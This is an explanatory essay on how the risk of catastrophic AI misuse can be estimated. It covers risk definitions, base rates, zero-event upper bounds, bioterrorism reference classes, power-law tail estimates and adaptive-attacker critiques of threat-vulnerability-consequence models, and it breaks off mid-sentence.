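# Measuring the risk of catastrophic misuse when attacks are rare, deliberate and without a known base rate

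## What would it mean to measure this risk?

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to cause mass casualties or comparable damage. The main concern is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because these models may help people build biological or cyber weapons that they could not build alone. No such catastrophe is on record. Developers still have to decide before each release how much protection a model needs, and regulators have to decide what to require of developers.

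One natural answer is to match the protection to the risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already moves towards this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that provide such models must assess the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. For misuse, that means estimating the likelihood of a deliberate act that people have almost never committed. Whether anyone can do this depends a good deal on what counts as a measurement.

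### Scenario, likelihood and harm

A common definition of risk dates from the disputes over nuclear reactors. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answer is a list. Each line holds a scenario $s$, its likelihood $p$ and its harm $x$, and the risk is the whole list:

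$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

They also separated risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it in a liner carries far less risk than crossing it in a rowboat, because the liner is a safeguard. In the AI case, the hazard is a model's ability to help with a weapon. The risk also depends on who can use the model, what those people want, and the safeguards in their way, such as refusal training, classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and limits on access. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticizes current company policies because they mostly set limits on what a model can do, known as capability thresholds, and measuring a capability measures a source of risk rather than the risk itself.

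For each scenario, Murray and colleagues calculate risk as a product of three terms:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{chance that an attempt succeeds} \times \text{harm per success}$$

For misuse, they split the first term again, into the number of actors who might try and the number of attempts each makes in a year. As an invented example, suppose that 20 groups worldwide each attempt a certain attack once a decade, which makes two attempts a year. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and a success kills 50,000 people, the expected harm is 2 × 0.001 × 50,000, or 100 deaths a year.

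AI can change any of the terms. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the number of capable attackers, that comes from using AI. If AI doubled the number of groups and tripled the success rate, expected harm would rise sixfold, from 100 to 600 deaths a year. Murray and colleagues call the original 100 deaths a year baseline risk and the additional 500 marginal risk.

The figure of 100 deaths a year is easy to misread because very different risks can share it. The invented attack kills nobody in almost every year and 50,000 people about once in five centuries, but its expected harm is the same as that of a dangerous stretch of road that kills 100 people every year. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, and preferred "probability and consequence". They treated risk as a curve showing the chance of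 exceeding each level of harm. Since nobody knows exactly where the curve lies, they proposed drawing a family of curves, each with a stated degree of confidence. Multiplication is still useful as bookkeeping, provided the analyst shows each term and gives it a range.

### Three difficulties

Three features of catastrophic misuse make the terms hard to fill in. People tend to run them together, but they do different damage.

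The first difficulty is rarity. Suppose a dam of some design fails on average once in 200 years. A 30-year record from one such dam has about an 86 per cent chance of showing no failure. A dam that fails once in 2,000 years will very probably show none either, so the record is little help in distinguishing the two. Engineers can pool the records of many similar dams, but deliberate mass-casualty attacks provide far less data to pool.

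An adaptive attacker, unlike a flood, observes the defences and changes plan in response. A burglar who finds a new lock on the front door, for example, tries the back. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) points out that an intelligent adversary goes where vulnerability and consequences are high, so the probability of each threat shifts as defenders harden targets. Threat, vulnerability and consequence are therefore not independent, and a probability estimated before a new defence is added may be wrong afterwards.

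The base rate is also unknown. A base rate is how often an event of a given kind happens per year, before anyone considers the specifics of a case. Suppose an agency has 10,000 job applicants a year and a test that catches 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest people. If 100 of the applicants are spies, the test flags 90 of them along with 99 honest people, so a flagged applicant has a roughly even chance of being a spy. If only one applicant is a spy, the test flags about 100 honest people and probably the spy, so the chance is less than 1 per cent. The test is equally good in both cases, but the agency can't work out how likely a flagged applicant is to be a spy without knowing how many spies apply, and it can't learn that number by improving the test.

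Other fields face these difficulties one at a time. Large asteroid impacts are very rare, but they are not deliberate, and craters provide a record from which to estimate their rate. Card fraudsters adapt constantly, but they strike so often that banks can observe how their methods change. Catastrophic misuse is rare, deliberate and without a known base rate, so statistics of past attacks can fill in only part of the equation.

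### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) proposed reserving the word "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, by calculation or from past experience. A fire insurer with 100,000 similar houses faces risk in this sense, because it can predict roughly how many will burn, though not which ones. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that no group of similar instances exists. Catastrophic misuse is mostly uncertainty by his definitions, although nearly everyone now calls it a risk.

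Kaplan and Garrick thought an event without a known base rate could still be given a probability. They distinguished frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, a numerical measure of someone's state of knowledge. To give probability a fixed meaning, they imagined drawing one coupon blindfolded from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that the coupon will be numbered 632 or lower, and the same person can have that degree of confidence about a horse race or a war. On this view, analysts need probability precisely when data are scarce. Knight conceded part of the point. He accepted that the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty does not affect how someone acts in a single isolated decision, because the person relies on a felt estimate in both cases.

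Anyone can put a number on the risk, but different people give different numbers. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational observers with identical evidence must assess a risk the same way. That may be right in principle, but specialists on misuse seldom have identical evidence, since some of it is secret and much of it is personal experience, and they also disagree about how to interpret the evidence they share. Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the probabilities or on the list of possible events. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines the term more broadly, to include disagreement over how the system works and how to value the outcomes.

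The incomplete list of possible events may be the worse problem. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with drug regulation. A regulator who suspects that a new medicine harms the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how it affects the patient, but not how often the drug causes it. The paper argues that nobody can list all the relevant events for frontier AI, and that this goes beyond what Knight described.

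Critics of reactor studies had raised a version of this objection, and Kaplan and Garrick answered it by adding one line to the list to cover all the scenarios that nobody has thought of. An analyst can then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to take into account that none of these scenarios has happened so far. This answer is somewhat persuasive for reactors of a settled design. It is less so for a technology that changes every few months, because the years without such an event were years of earlier and less capable models. The analyst must also estimate the harm for the extra line, which is hard to do for an event that nobody can describe.

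Harm is often easier to estimate than likelihood once someone has described the event. Carpenter and colleagues cite an exercise under the United States' terrorism insurance law, in which insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical radiological bomb in Atlanta. The insurers assume the attack happens, so they don't need to estimate how likely it is.

### Three strengths of measurement

People who ask for "the risk" may want any of three things, and these differ in how much they demand of the evidence.

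The most demanding measure is an absolute probability, such as a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than a given number of people. A regulator can compare this figure with a risk threshold, a limit stated as a probability or expected amount of harm. Murray and colleagues cite an example from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. An absolute figure also lets a government compare misuse with other dangers and decide how much money to spend on each. Kaplan and Garrick insisted that a risk can be judged acceptable or unacceptable only in combination with its costs and benefits. Weighing them together requires knowing the size of the risk.

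A relative change, such as "twice as likely as without AI", can be estimated without knowing how likely the attack was to begin with. In the invented example, the increase would be sixfold whether the baseline was 100 deaths a year or one. A developer can use a ratio to compare a new model with the last one, or the same model with and without a safeguard. But a ratio isn't enough to judge whether the increase is tolerable, because that also depends on the baseline. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds one in a million, while doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance adds a full percentage point, which is enormous for a catastrophe. Anyone who blocks a release because a model "doubles the risk" has therefore, perhaps without noticing, made an assumption about the baseline.

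The least demanding kind of measurement is a ranking of scenarios by how much they worry specialists. Paté-Cornell (2025) notes that a qualitative assessment usually produces results of this sort, in which a risk is "small" or bigger than another. Rankings help set priorities, such as which scenario to test first or where to put the next safety researcher. They don't help decide how much to spend in total or whether to release at all, since the top risk on a list may be negligible and the bottom one intolerable. If one scenario is more likely to cause small harms and another is more likely to cause very large ones, even their ranking depends on how we weigh deaths in one large event against deaths in many small ones.

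The EU code lets companies express risk as a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that pairs a likelihood with an impact, or a probability distribution, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). That flexibility is sensible given the state of the evidence, but it means two companies can both comply with risk statements that support quite different decisions. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

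### Two tests of feasibility

Since anyone can produce a number, the useful question about an estimate is whether it deserves to influence anything. Two tests help to decide.

One test of a risk estimate is whether outcomes can show it to be wrong. The aviation limit can be checked because 10,000 aircraft in constant flight would accumulate a billion flight hours in about eleven and a half years, although a single aircraft would need more than 114,000 years. An estimated one in 10,000 yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe can't be checked this way, because there is only one world to observe, and a decade without an attack is almost as likely if the true figure is ten times higher. Some relative claims are easier to check. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damages over the baseline. If yearly figures show no effect, reviewers know that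 something in the model needs attention. This works for ordinary cybercrime, where losses occur every year, but much less well for biological attacks, whose absence in recent years gives, as they observe, only an upper bound.

The Department of Homeland Security had plenty of numerical estimates of risk, including terrorism risk. But the National Research Council committee found that, outside natural disasters, none of the department's risk methods was yet adequate to support decisions, because their validity and reliability had not been tested.

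The other test is whether the estimate is narrow enough to change a decision. Suppose a regulator would block a model if the yearly chance of catastrophe exceeded one in 10,000, and specialists put that chance somewhere between one in a hundred and one in a million. The limit falls inside that range, so the regulator still can't tell whether to block the model. If the limit were one in ten, the same estimate would be enough to allow the model, because the whole range falls below it. How narrow an estimate needs to be therefore depends on the decision, and a very rough one is sometimes enough.

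An estimate can be checkable or precise enough to act on without being both. "Between zero and fifty serious attempts next year" may be checkable, but it is useless for most purposes. "A 0.013 per cent chance per year" is precise enough to act on, but no one alive will find out whether it was right. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions in such conditions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

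### Fixed rules and risk scores

All this matters more because some controls do not depend on an estimate, so there is an alternative to relying on an imperfect one. A rule-based control is a fixed requirement that applies to every case in its scope, regardless of estimated risk. At an airport, for example, every passenger walks through the scanner. A risk-based control varies in strictness with the estimated risk of the user, request, product or model, as when officers search some passengers further because of their risk scores. An AI developer could use a rule-based control by verifying the identity of every customer who wants a certain biological tool, or a risk-based control by asking for identification only when a customer's requests look suspicious.

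Risk-based controls are attractive because, with good estimates, they put effort where the danger is and leave most people alone. Poor estimates send that effort to the wrong place, and nobody may notice until an attack succeeds. An adaptive attacker makes this worse, because a person who knows roughly what raises the score can try to keep it low. A fixed rule avoids these errors because it needs no estimate for the individual case. However, it burdens many harmless users, and someone still has to judge which activities are dangerous enough to fall under it. That judgement can often rest on a ranking or on the size of the possible harm, whereas a finely graded score needs something closer to a probability. How much of the protection against catastrophic misuse should rely on scores therefore depends partly on which terms of the equation anyone can estimate.

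## What can past attacks tell us about the rate?

Even a record with no events can be used to estimate an upper limit on their rate. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a certain complication can be fairly confident that it happens in fewer than 3 per cent of operations, though not that it never happens. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule of thumb for calculating this limit, which is to divide three by the number of patients.

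The rule works for years as well as for patients. Suppose that attacks of some kind happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ a year. The chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that a quiet record leaves standing:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

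At the conventional 5 per cent threshold, fifty years without an attack rule out only rates above about 6 per cent a year. Any higher rate would have produced at least one attack in more than 19 out of 20 such periods. The record is therefore compatible with one attack every 20 years and with one every 10,000 years.

If AI doubled the rate of catastrophic attacks, people alive today would probably not find out by counting them. If the rate rose from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the chance of a decade without an attack would fall only from about 90 to 82 per cent. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would, after such a decade, favour the lower one by about 52 to 48. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 300 years without an attack. A decade with at least one attack would be only slightly stronger evidence, since it is about twice as likely at the higher rate.

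### How much the starting estimate matters

A Bayesian analyst combines the record with a prior, which is a judgement about the rate made before looking at the record. In the simplest version, the prior counts as $a$ imaginary attacks in $b$ imaginary years. After $n$ real attacks in $T$ real years, the estimated rate is

$$\frac{a + n}{b + T}$$

Suppose one analyst's prior counts as much as observing one attack in 10 years, and another's as much as observing one in 1,000 years. After 50 years without an attack, the first estimates an annual rate of 1/60, or 1.7 per cent, and the second 1/1,050, or about 0.1 per cent. If one attack had happened in those 50 years, their estimates would be 3.3 and 0.19 per cent. In both cases the estimates differ by a factor of more than 17, entirely because the analysts started with different priors.

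Statisticians have devised priors meant to express ignorance, but these give different results when no events have been observed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new dye for X-ray imaging that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The three-over-n rule puts the upper limit on the reaction rate at 1.8 per cent. The supposedly neutral priors give upper limits from almost zero to 1.8 per cent, and with only 10 patients they would give limits as high as 24 per cent. The paper recommends basing the prior on what is already known. An older dye caused reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a prior built around that figure lowers the upper limit to 0.11 per cent.

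They also warn against treating an upper limit as the cautious choice. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper limit as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8 per cent chance of having the disorder, while using their best estimate gave 5.3 per cent. The "conservative" figure therefore made the disorder look less likely. The same can happen with misuse. An analyst who takes 6 per cent a year as the normal rate of attacks will find an attack soon after a model's release less surprising than it should be, and will be slower to suspect the model.

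### Three attacks

The closest evidence on the rate of catastrophic misuse is the history of biological and chemical attacks by non-state groups and individuals, because there is no similar, older risk whose rate we could use. Three cases dominate that history.

In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious commune in Oregon contaminated food in local restaurants, hoping to keep residents from voting in a county election. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) describes a small project with limited resources that most of the commune knew nothing about. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

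Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese cult, sought biological weapons for the express purpose of causing human extinction, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used a chemical weapon instead, killing more than a dozen people and injuring many more.

The anthrax letters sent to American media and politicians in 2001 infected at least 17 people, five of whom died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial, so his motive is still partly inferred.

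In these cases, greater ambition and resources did not reliably lead to more harm. The group that wanted to end humanity killed fewer people than many ordinary bombings do, and the biological attack that made the most people ill had the most modest purpose. This could be evidence that biological weapons are hard to use even for people with money and training, which is the view Turner and colleagues take. But these attackers had to rely on their own expertise, and three cases are too few to show how much of the difficulty was a lack of knowledge that an AI system could now supply.

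### Which events to count

An analyst who wants a rate has to choose a reference class, the set of past events that count as being of the same kind. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, used a database that includes plans and threats as well as attacks. It classifies each event by the weapon the attackers intended to use, even if they ended up with another, and four of its biological events involved sewage. Millett and Snyder-Beattie rely on a 2015 report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, whose list of bioterrorism incidents includes many hoaxes. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a review of biosecurity threats, gives a smaller count of terrorist attacks with biological agents. Dividing each count by its years gives very different rates:

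| What counts as an event | Period | Events | Rate per year | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological plots, threats and attacks by non-state groups or individuals | 1990–2020 | 123 | 4 | Tin and colleagues |
| Bioterrorism incidents, including hoaxes | 1972–2014 | 42 | 1 | Millett and Snyder-Beattie |
| Terrorist attacks with biological agents | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 | *From pandemics to preparedness* |
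| Bioterrorism incidents that killed anyone | 1972–2014 | 1 | 0.02 | Millett and Snyder-Beattie |
| Bioterrorism incidents that killed 1,000 or more | 1972–2014 | 0 | below 0.07 | Millett and Snyder-Beattie |

The rates in the first and fourth rows differ by a factor of about 170, and both are defensible estimates of how often bioterrorism happens. The broad classes have enough events to give a stable rate, but most of those events hurt nobody. The class that resembles catastrophic misuse has no events, so we can only put the three-over-T upper limit on its rate.

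Counts of harm vary too. Tin and colleagues report 965 deaths from chemical events between 1990 and 2020, while *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* finds only 44 deaths over a longer period. The second source lists seven deaths for the Tokyo attack, apparently because it covers only part of the attack.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, or about one every five years. They halve this rate to 10 per cent a year, because many of the cases occurred in wars between great powers and most predate the treaty that bans these weapons. The adjustment is reasonable, but another analyst could just as reasonably have divided the rate by five.

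### Estimating the chance of a very large attack

When there are no past attacks of the relevant size to count, researchers can study attacks of every size and use the pattern to estimate how often a huge one should occur. Clauset and Woodard (2013) did this for terrorism in general in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They estimated the probability of at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 happening somewhere in the world between 1968 and 2007. They set the threshold at 2,749 deaths, the toll in New York, and removed that attack from their database of 13,274 deadly attacks. The largest remaining attack was a 2007 truck bombing in Iraq that killed about 500 people.

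The death tolls are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. Some attacks kill hundreds of times as many people as the typical one. Above 10 deaths, the data fit a power law in which the chance that an attack kills at least $x$ people is proportional to $x^{-1.4}$, so an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare.

The core of the estimate can be worked out by hand. The database has 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths. Under the power law, the chance that any one of them reaches 2,749 deaths is $(2749/10)^{-1.4}$, or about 1 in 2,600. The expected number of such attacks is 994/2,600, or 0.38, so the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-0.38}$, about 32 per cent. To test how much this depended on the particular attacks in the database, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from it, refitted the curve to each and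 recorded the spread of answers. They also tried two other curves that fitted about as well, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, whose tails eventually thin out faster. Their main result was 11 to 35 per cent over the 40 years, or roughly 0.3 to 1.1 per cent a year.

The journal printed six comments with the paper, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. In one of them, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, which includes the power law as a special case. They also varied the cut-off, the death toll above which an attack counts as part of the tail. The same data then gave quite different answers:

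| Curve fitted to the largest attacks | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, cut-off chosen by the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, cut-off at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential, cut-off at 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal, cut-off at 10 | 11% | 6–17% |
| Generalized Pareto, cut-off at 10 | 9% | 3–18% |
| Generalized Pareto, cut-off at 50 | 1% | 0–7% |
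| Generalized Pareto, cut-off at 100 | about 0% | 0–0.2% |

Choosing which past attacks to include raises the reference-class problem again. Reich and Porter compare it to rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms account for most of the data but tropical storms account for most of the extremes, so data on thunderstorms are a doubtful guide to tropical storms. They ask whether the 853 attacks with more than 10 deaths are comparable to 9/11. But raising the cut-off to 100 deaths leaves only 33 attacks for estimating the curve.

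Mohler (2013) found a similar sensitivity for explosives, the weapon with the highest estimated chance of causing an attack of this size. Using a curve that bends at 80 deaths lowered the estimate from 37 to about 4 per cent, although he acknowledged that the 43 attacks beyond the bend may be too few for a reliable estimate. He also asked whether an attack with a knife or a gun could kill 10,000 people, as a power law with no upper limit implies.

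The intervals may be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran Clauset and Woodard's method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. The 90 per cent intervals contained it about 90 per cent of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64 and 71 per cent of the time in the other two.

Clauset and Woodard replied in their *Rejoinder* (2013) that the power law deserves some priority because it is the only one of these curves with a published mechanism that would produce it in terrorism. They also argued that flexible curves can overfit when few attacks lie above the cut-off. Both points have some force, and Reich and Porter agree that the power-law results depend much less on the cut-off. But Clauset and Woodard concede that modern statistics offers no clear way to choose between models that fit the data and disagree about the extremes. The data can support the claim that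 9/11 was not a freak event, but they can't establish it, and they certainly can't supply a probability to within a factor of two.

The rate is even harder to estimate for biological and chemical attacks. Clauset and Woodard estimate a 2.3 per cent chance of a biological or chemical attack of this size over the 40 years, with an interval from 0 to 8.5 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a published power law for these weapons in which an attack ten times as deadly is only about three times as rare. An attack that kills 10,000 people is about 30 times rarer than one that kills 10 on that curve, compared with about 16,000 times rarer on the curve for terrorism in general. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend their curve to attacks that kill 5 billion people, far beyond any data, and describe the result as useful only for comparing orders of magnitude.

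If the tail is close to that heavy, most of the expected deaths come from attacks larger than any yet seen. An average over past attacks would then usually be too low, because it leaves out those larger attacks.

### Is the rate constant?

The rate of terrorist attacks changes over time, although every calculation so far has assumed it is steady. In Clauset and Woodard's data, deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Chemical attacks reached 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year by 2020–2021, according to *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*.

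Clauset and Woodard made three forecasts of the chance of another 9/11-sized attack in 2012–2021. With 400 deadly attacks a year the chance was 4 to 12 per cent, with 2,000 it was 19 to 46 per cent, and with 10,000 it was 64 to 94 per cent. Mohler observed that this spread came more from uncertainty about the number of attacks than from the choice of curve. His own model, which let the rate drift over time, supported the middle forecast. A decade with no such attack would have been unsurprising under either of the two lower forecasts, so waiting could not have done much to show which of them was more accurate.

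The record also leaves out attacks that failed early or that nobody recognized. Investigators first blamed the Oregon outbreak, the largest bioterrorist attack in American history, on poor food handling. They learned it was deliberate only when the commune collapsed and members confessed. If the group had held together, the outbreak might still be listed as food poisoning. Tin and colleagues warn that their database, built from public sources, probably misses events in countries with weak or restricted media.

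Foiled plots also matter because a count of successful attacks doesn't show how many were attempted. As Clauset and Woodard point out, their figures describe attacks that got past whatever prevention existed at the time. A record with no successful attacks may mean that few people try, or that many try and fail, and the difference affects how much AI could raise the risk. Suppose that one attempt in 100 succeeds. Fifty years without a success are then consistent with as many as six attempts a year, because 6 × 0.01 is the 6 per cent limit. If AI raised the success rate to one in 10, six attempts a year would produce a successful attack about every 20 months. If hardly anyone has been trying, the same improvement would make little difference. The success rate can also change without AI, when defences lapse or attackers adapt to them.

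New technology shortens the useful record. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their estimates, because they are based on history, miss the main source of future risk, which is technology that gives many more people access to advanced weapons. An analyst who thinks that only the last two years resemble the present has to set $T$ at 2, which raises the upper limit to 1.5 attacks a year, so high that it rules out almost nothing. Using all 50 years gives a tighter limit, but it assumes that AI has made no difference, which is the point in dispute.

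### What a loose limit can refute

Even a loose limit on the rate, like the one Murray and colleagues draw from the lack of recent biological attacks, can refute some alarming claims. If biological attacks with thousands of deaths happened once every five years on average, the chance of having none in 50 years would be about 1 in 22,000.

The same test applies to claims about current AI, and it can reject a high predicted rate sooner than a low one. Suppose a forecaster says that the models now on the market will lead to one mass-casualty attack a year. Three years without such an attack would be enough to reject that forecast at the usual 95% confidence level, whatever happened before the models existed. Rejecting a forecast of one attack a decade would take 30 years without an attack.

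Reassuring claims are much harder to support in this way. A rate of 1 per cent a year is well below the 6 per cent limit, but for an attack that killed a million people it would still mean 10,000 expected deaths a year. To confirm from the absence of attacks alone that the rate was below one in 10,000 a year, a regulator would need a record 30,000 years long.

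## Why do ordinary risk calculations fail against an attacker who adapts?

If past attacks can't supply a rate, an analyst can break an attack into parts and estimate each part separately. Security agencies often do this with the formula

$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{consequence}$$

Threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Murray and colleagues' equation for AI misuse has the same three parts, but it uses attempts per year instead of the probability of an attempt. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) proposed assessing infrastructure by considering consequences, vulnerability and threat in turn, then comparing the costs and benefits of possible defences.

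An adaptive attacker responds to new defences, so lowering vulnerability in one place can raise threat in another. The formula gives the wrong risk if the analyst leaves the threat estimate unchanged.

### Two routes

Suppose an attacker can use route A or route B. These could be two ports, or two AI models with different safeguards. Analysts judge that the attacker will choose A with a probability of 80 per cent and B with a probability of 20 per cent, and that an attempt by either route succeeds half the time. Leaving consequence aside, the chance of a successful attack is

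$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.50$$

The defender then hardens route A, which cuts its success rate to 10 per cent. If the analysts keep the same probabilities for the attacker's choice, the new figure is

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.18$$

The calculated risk has fallen by 64 per cent, but the actual risk is still 0.50 if the attacker sees the change and switches to B, which succeeds half the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation wrongly assumes that the attacker will still favour A after the defender has made it a bad choice.

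Criminologists call this switching "displacement", and field studies suggest that it is often incomplete. If a share $s$ of the attackers who would have used A switch to B, the risk is $0.18 + 0.32s$, or 0.34 if half of them switch.

Fixed probabilities can also lead the defender to buy the wrong defence. Suppose the same money could instead cut the success rate on both routes to 30 per cent. With fixed probabilities, the attacker's overall chance of success is 0.30 under this plan and 0.18 if only A is hardened, so hardening A looks better. But if the attacker always switches, the chance is 0.50 with only A hardened and still 0.30 with both routes protected.

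### The Department of Homeland Security's event tree

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made a very large calculation of this kind in its 2006 Biological Threat Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of a deliberate release. A 2004 presidential directive had called for such assessments every two years to guide spending on biodefence.

A National Research Council committee reviewed the method in a 2008 report subtitled *A Call for Change*. Its chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* explains how the calculation worked.

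DHS used an event tree, a technique it took from studies of nuclear reactor safety. The tree branches wherever events could go in more than one way, and each branch has a probability. A path from the first event to the last is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. If an attacker picks a certain target with probability 0.2, picks a certain agent with probability 0.1, and escapes detection with probability 0.5, that path has a probability of 0.01. The analyst multiplies each path's probability by its expected deaths and adds up the results.

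The DHS tree had 17 stages. Some were decisions by the attackers and others were opportunities for the authorities to stop them, but the tree treated both as random events, and experts supplied the probabilities. The largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario might have a probability of about one in 10 billion and cause tens of thousands of deaths.

The committee's most serious objection was that DHS had asked experts to predict the attackers' choices and then used those predictions as inputs. The committee thought an analyst should instead work out the probable choices from what attackers want, what they can do and what they can see of the defences. If scientists discovered that one of the agents was far more effective than anyone had thought, the tree would still give attackers the same probability of choosing it. The 80 and 20 per cent in the two-route example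 are also fixed inputs, and would stay the same if the attackers had reason to change their choice.

Experts could in principle consider everything relevant when estimating each probability. The committee thought this would be very difficult for such a complex decision, and saw no evidence that anyone had done the necessary analysis.

It also found errors that had nothing to do with adaptation. If attackers who have succeeded once get away with each further attack with probability $\lambda$, the expected number of attacks is $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 10 when $\lambda$ is 0.9. The formula in the DHS report gave 1.25, and the department's contractor later offered a replacement that gave 91. DHS had also divided all its results by an undisclosed constant so that they added up to one. A new defence that cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds would therefore not have changed any published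 figure. The results could rank the agents but could not show how large the total risk was or whether it was falling.

DHS could correct the formula and publish the constant without changing its approach, but it needed a different model of the attacker to address the main objection. The National Academies committee advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had fixed all these problems.

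### Limits of the formula itself

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that the trouble goes beyond any one agency's use of the formula. One of his objections is that it ignores correlations between its terms. When threat $T$ and vulnerability $V$ vary together, the average of their product is not the product of their averages:

$$E[TV] = E[T]\,E[V] + \mathrm{Cov}(T,V)$$

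A hypothetical site has guards on half of all days. An attack would have a 10 per cent chance of success on a guarded day and a 90 per cent chance on an unguarded one, so average vulnerability is 50 per cent. The attacker never strikes on guarded days and has a 2 per cent chance of striking on each unguarded day, so the average chance of an attack is 1 per cent a day. Multiplying the two averages gives a 0.5 per cent daily chance of a successful attack. The true average is 0.9 per cent, because every attack comes on an unguarded day, when the chance of success is 90 per cent.

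An analyst could avoid this error by defining vulnerability as the success rate on days when attacks happen, which is 90 per cent. But that number depends on the attacker as well as the site. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives the example of an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some chosen level. A patient attacker sets that level high and has a higher success rate than an impatient one against identical defences, so "vulnerability" partly measures the attacker's patience, which the formula has no term for.

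Cox also objected that risks calculated with the formula cannot be added together and are a poor guide to spending. In the two-route example, route A seems to contribute 0.40 of the risk and route B 0.10, but closing A completely removes none of the risk if the attacker moves to B.

Even without displacement, a risk score measures how large a risk is, not how much a given sum of money would reduce it. If a million dollars would cut a risk of 100 expected deaths by 1 per cent and a risk of 20 expected deaths by half, it would prevent one expected death in the first case and ten in the second, although the first risk has the higher score.

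### When the attacker knows more

An attacker who learns the results of a risk assessment can make them wrong. Brown and Cox imagine that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the authorities will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. That leaves only the third attack, so the ranking is now wrong. A different attacker, unsure what would work, chooses whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed. That ranking comes true, but a random one would have too, because the attacker would have followed it.

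Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, and plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts deaths from either to 200,000.

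A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B. Now suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, and the attacker goes ahead with it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Heavy protection against B is now expected to save

$$0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000 \text{ lives}$$

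while light protection against both plans is expected to save

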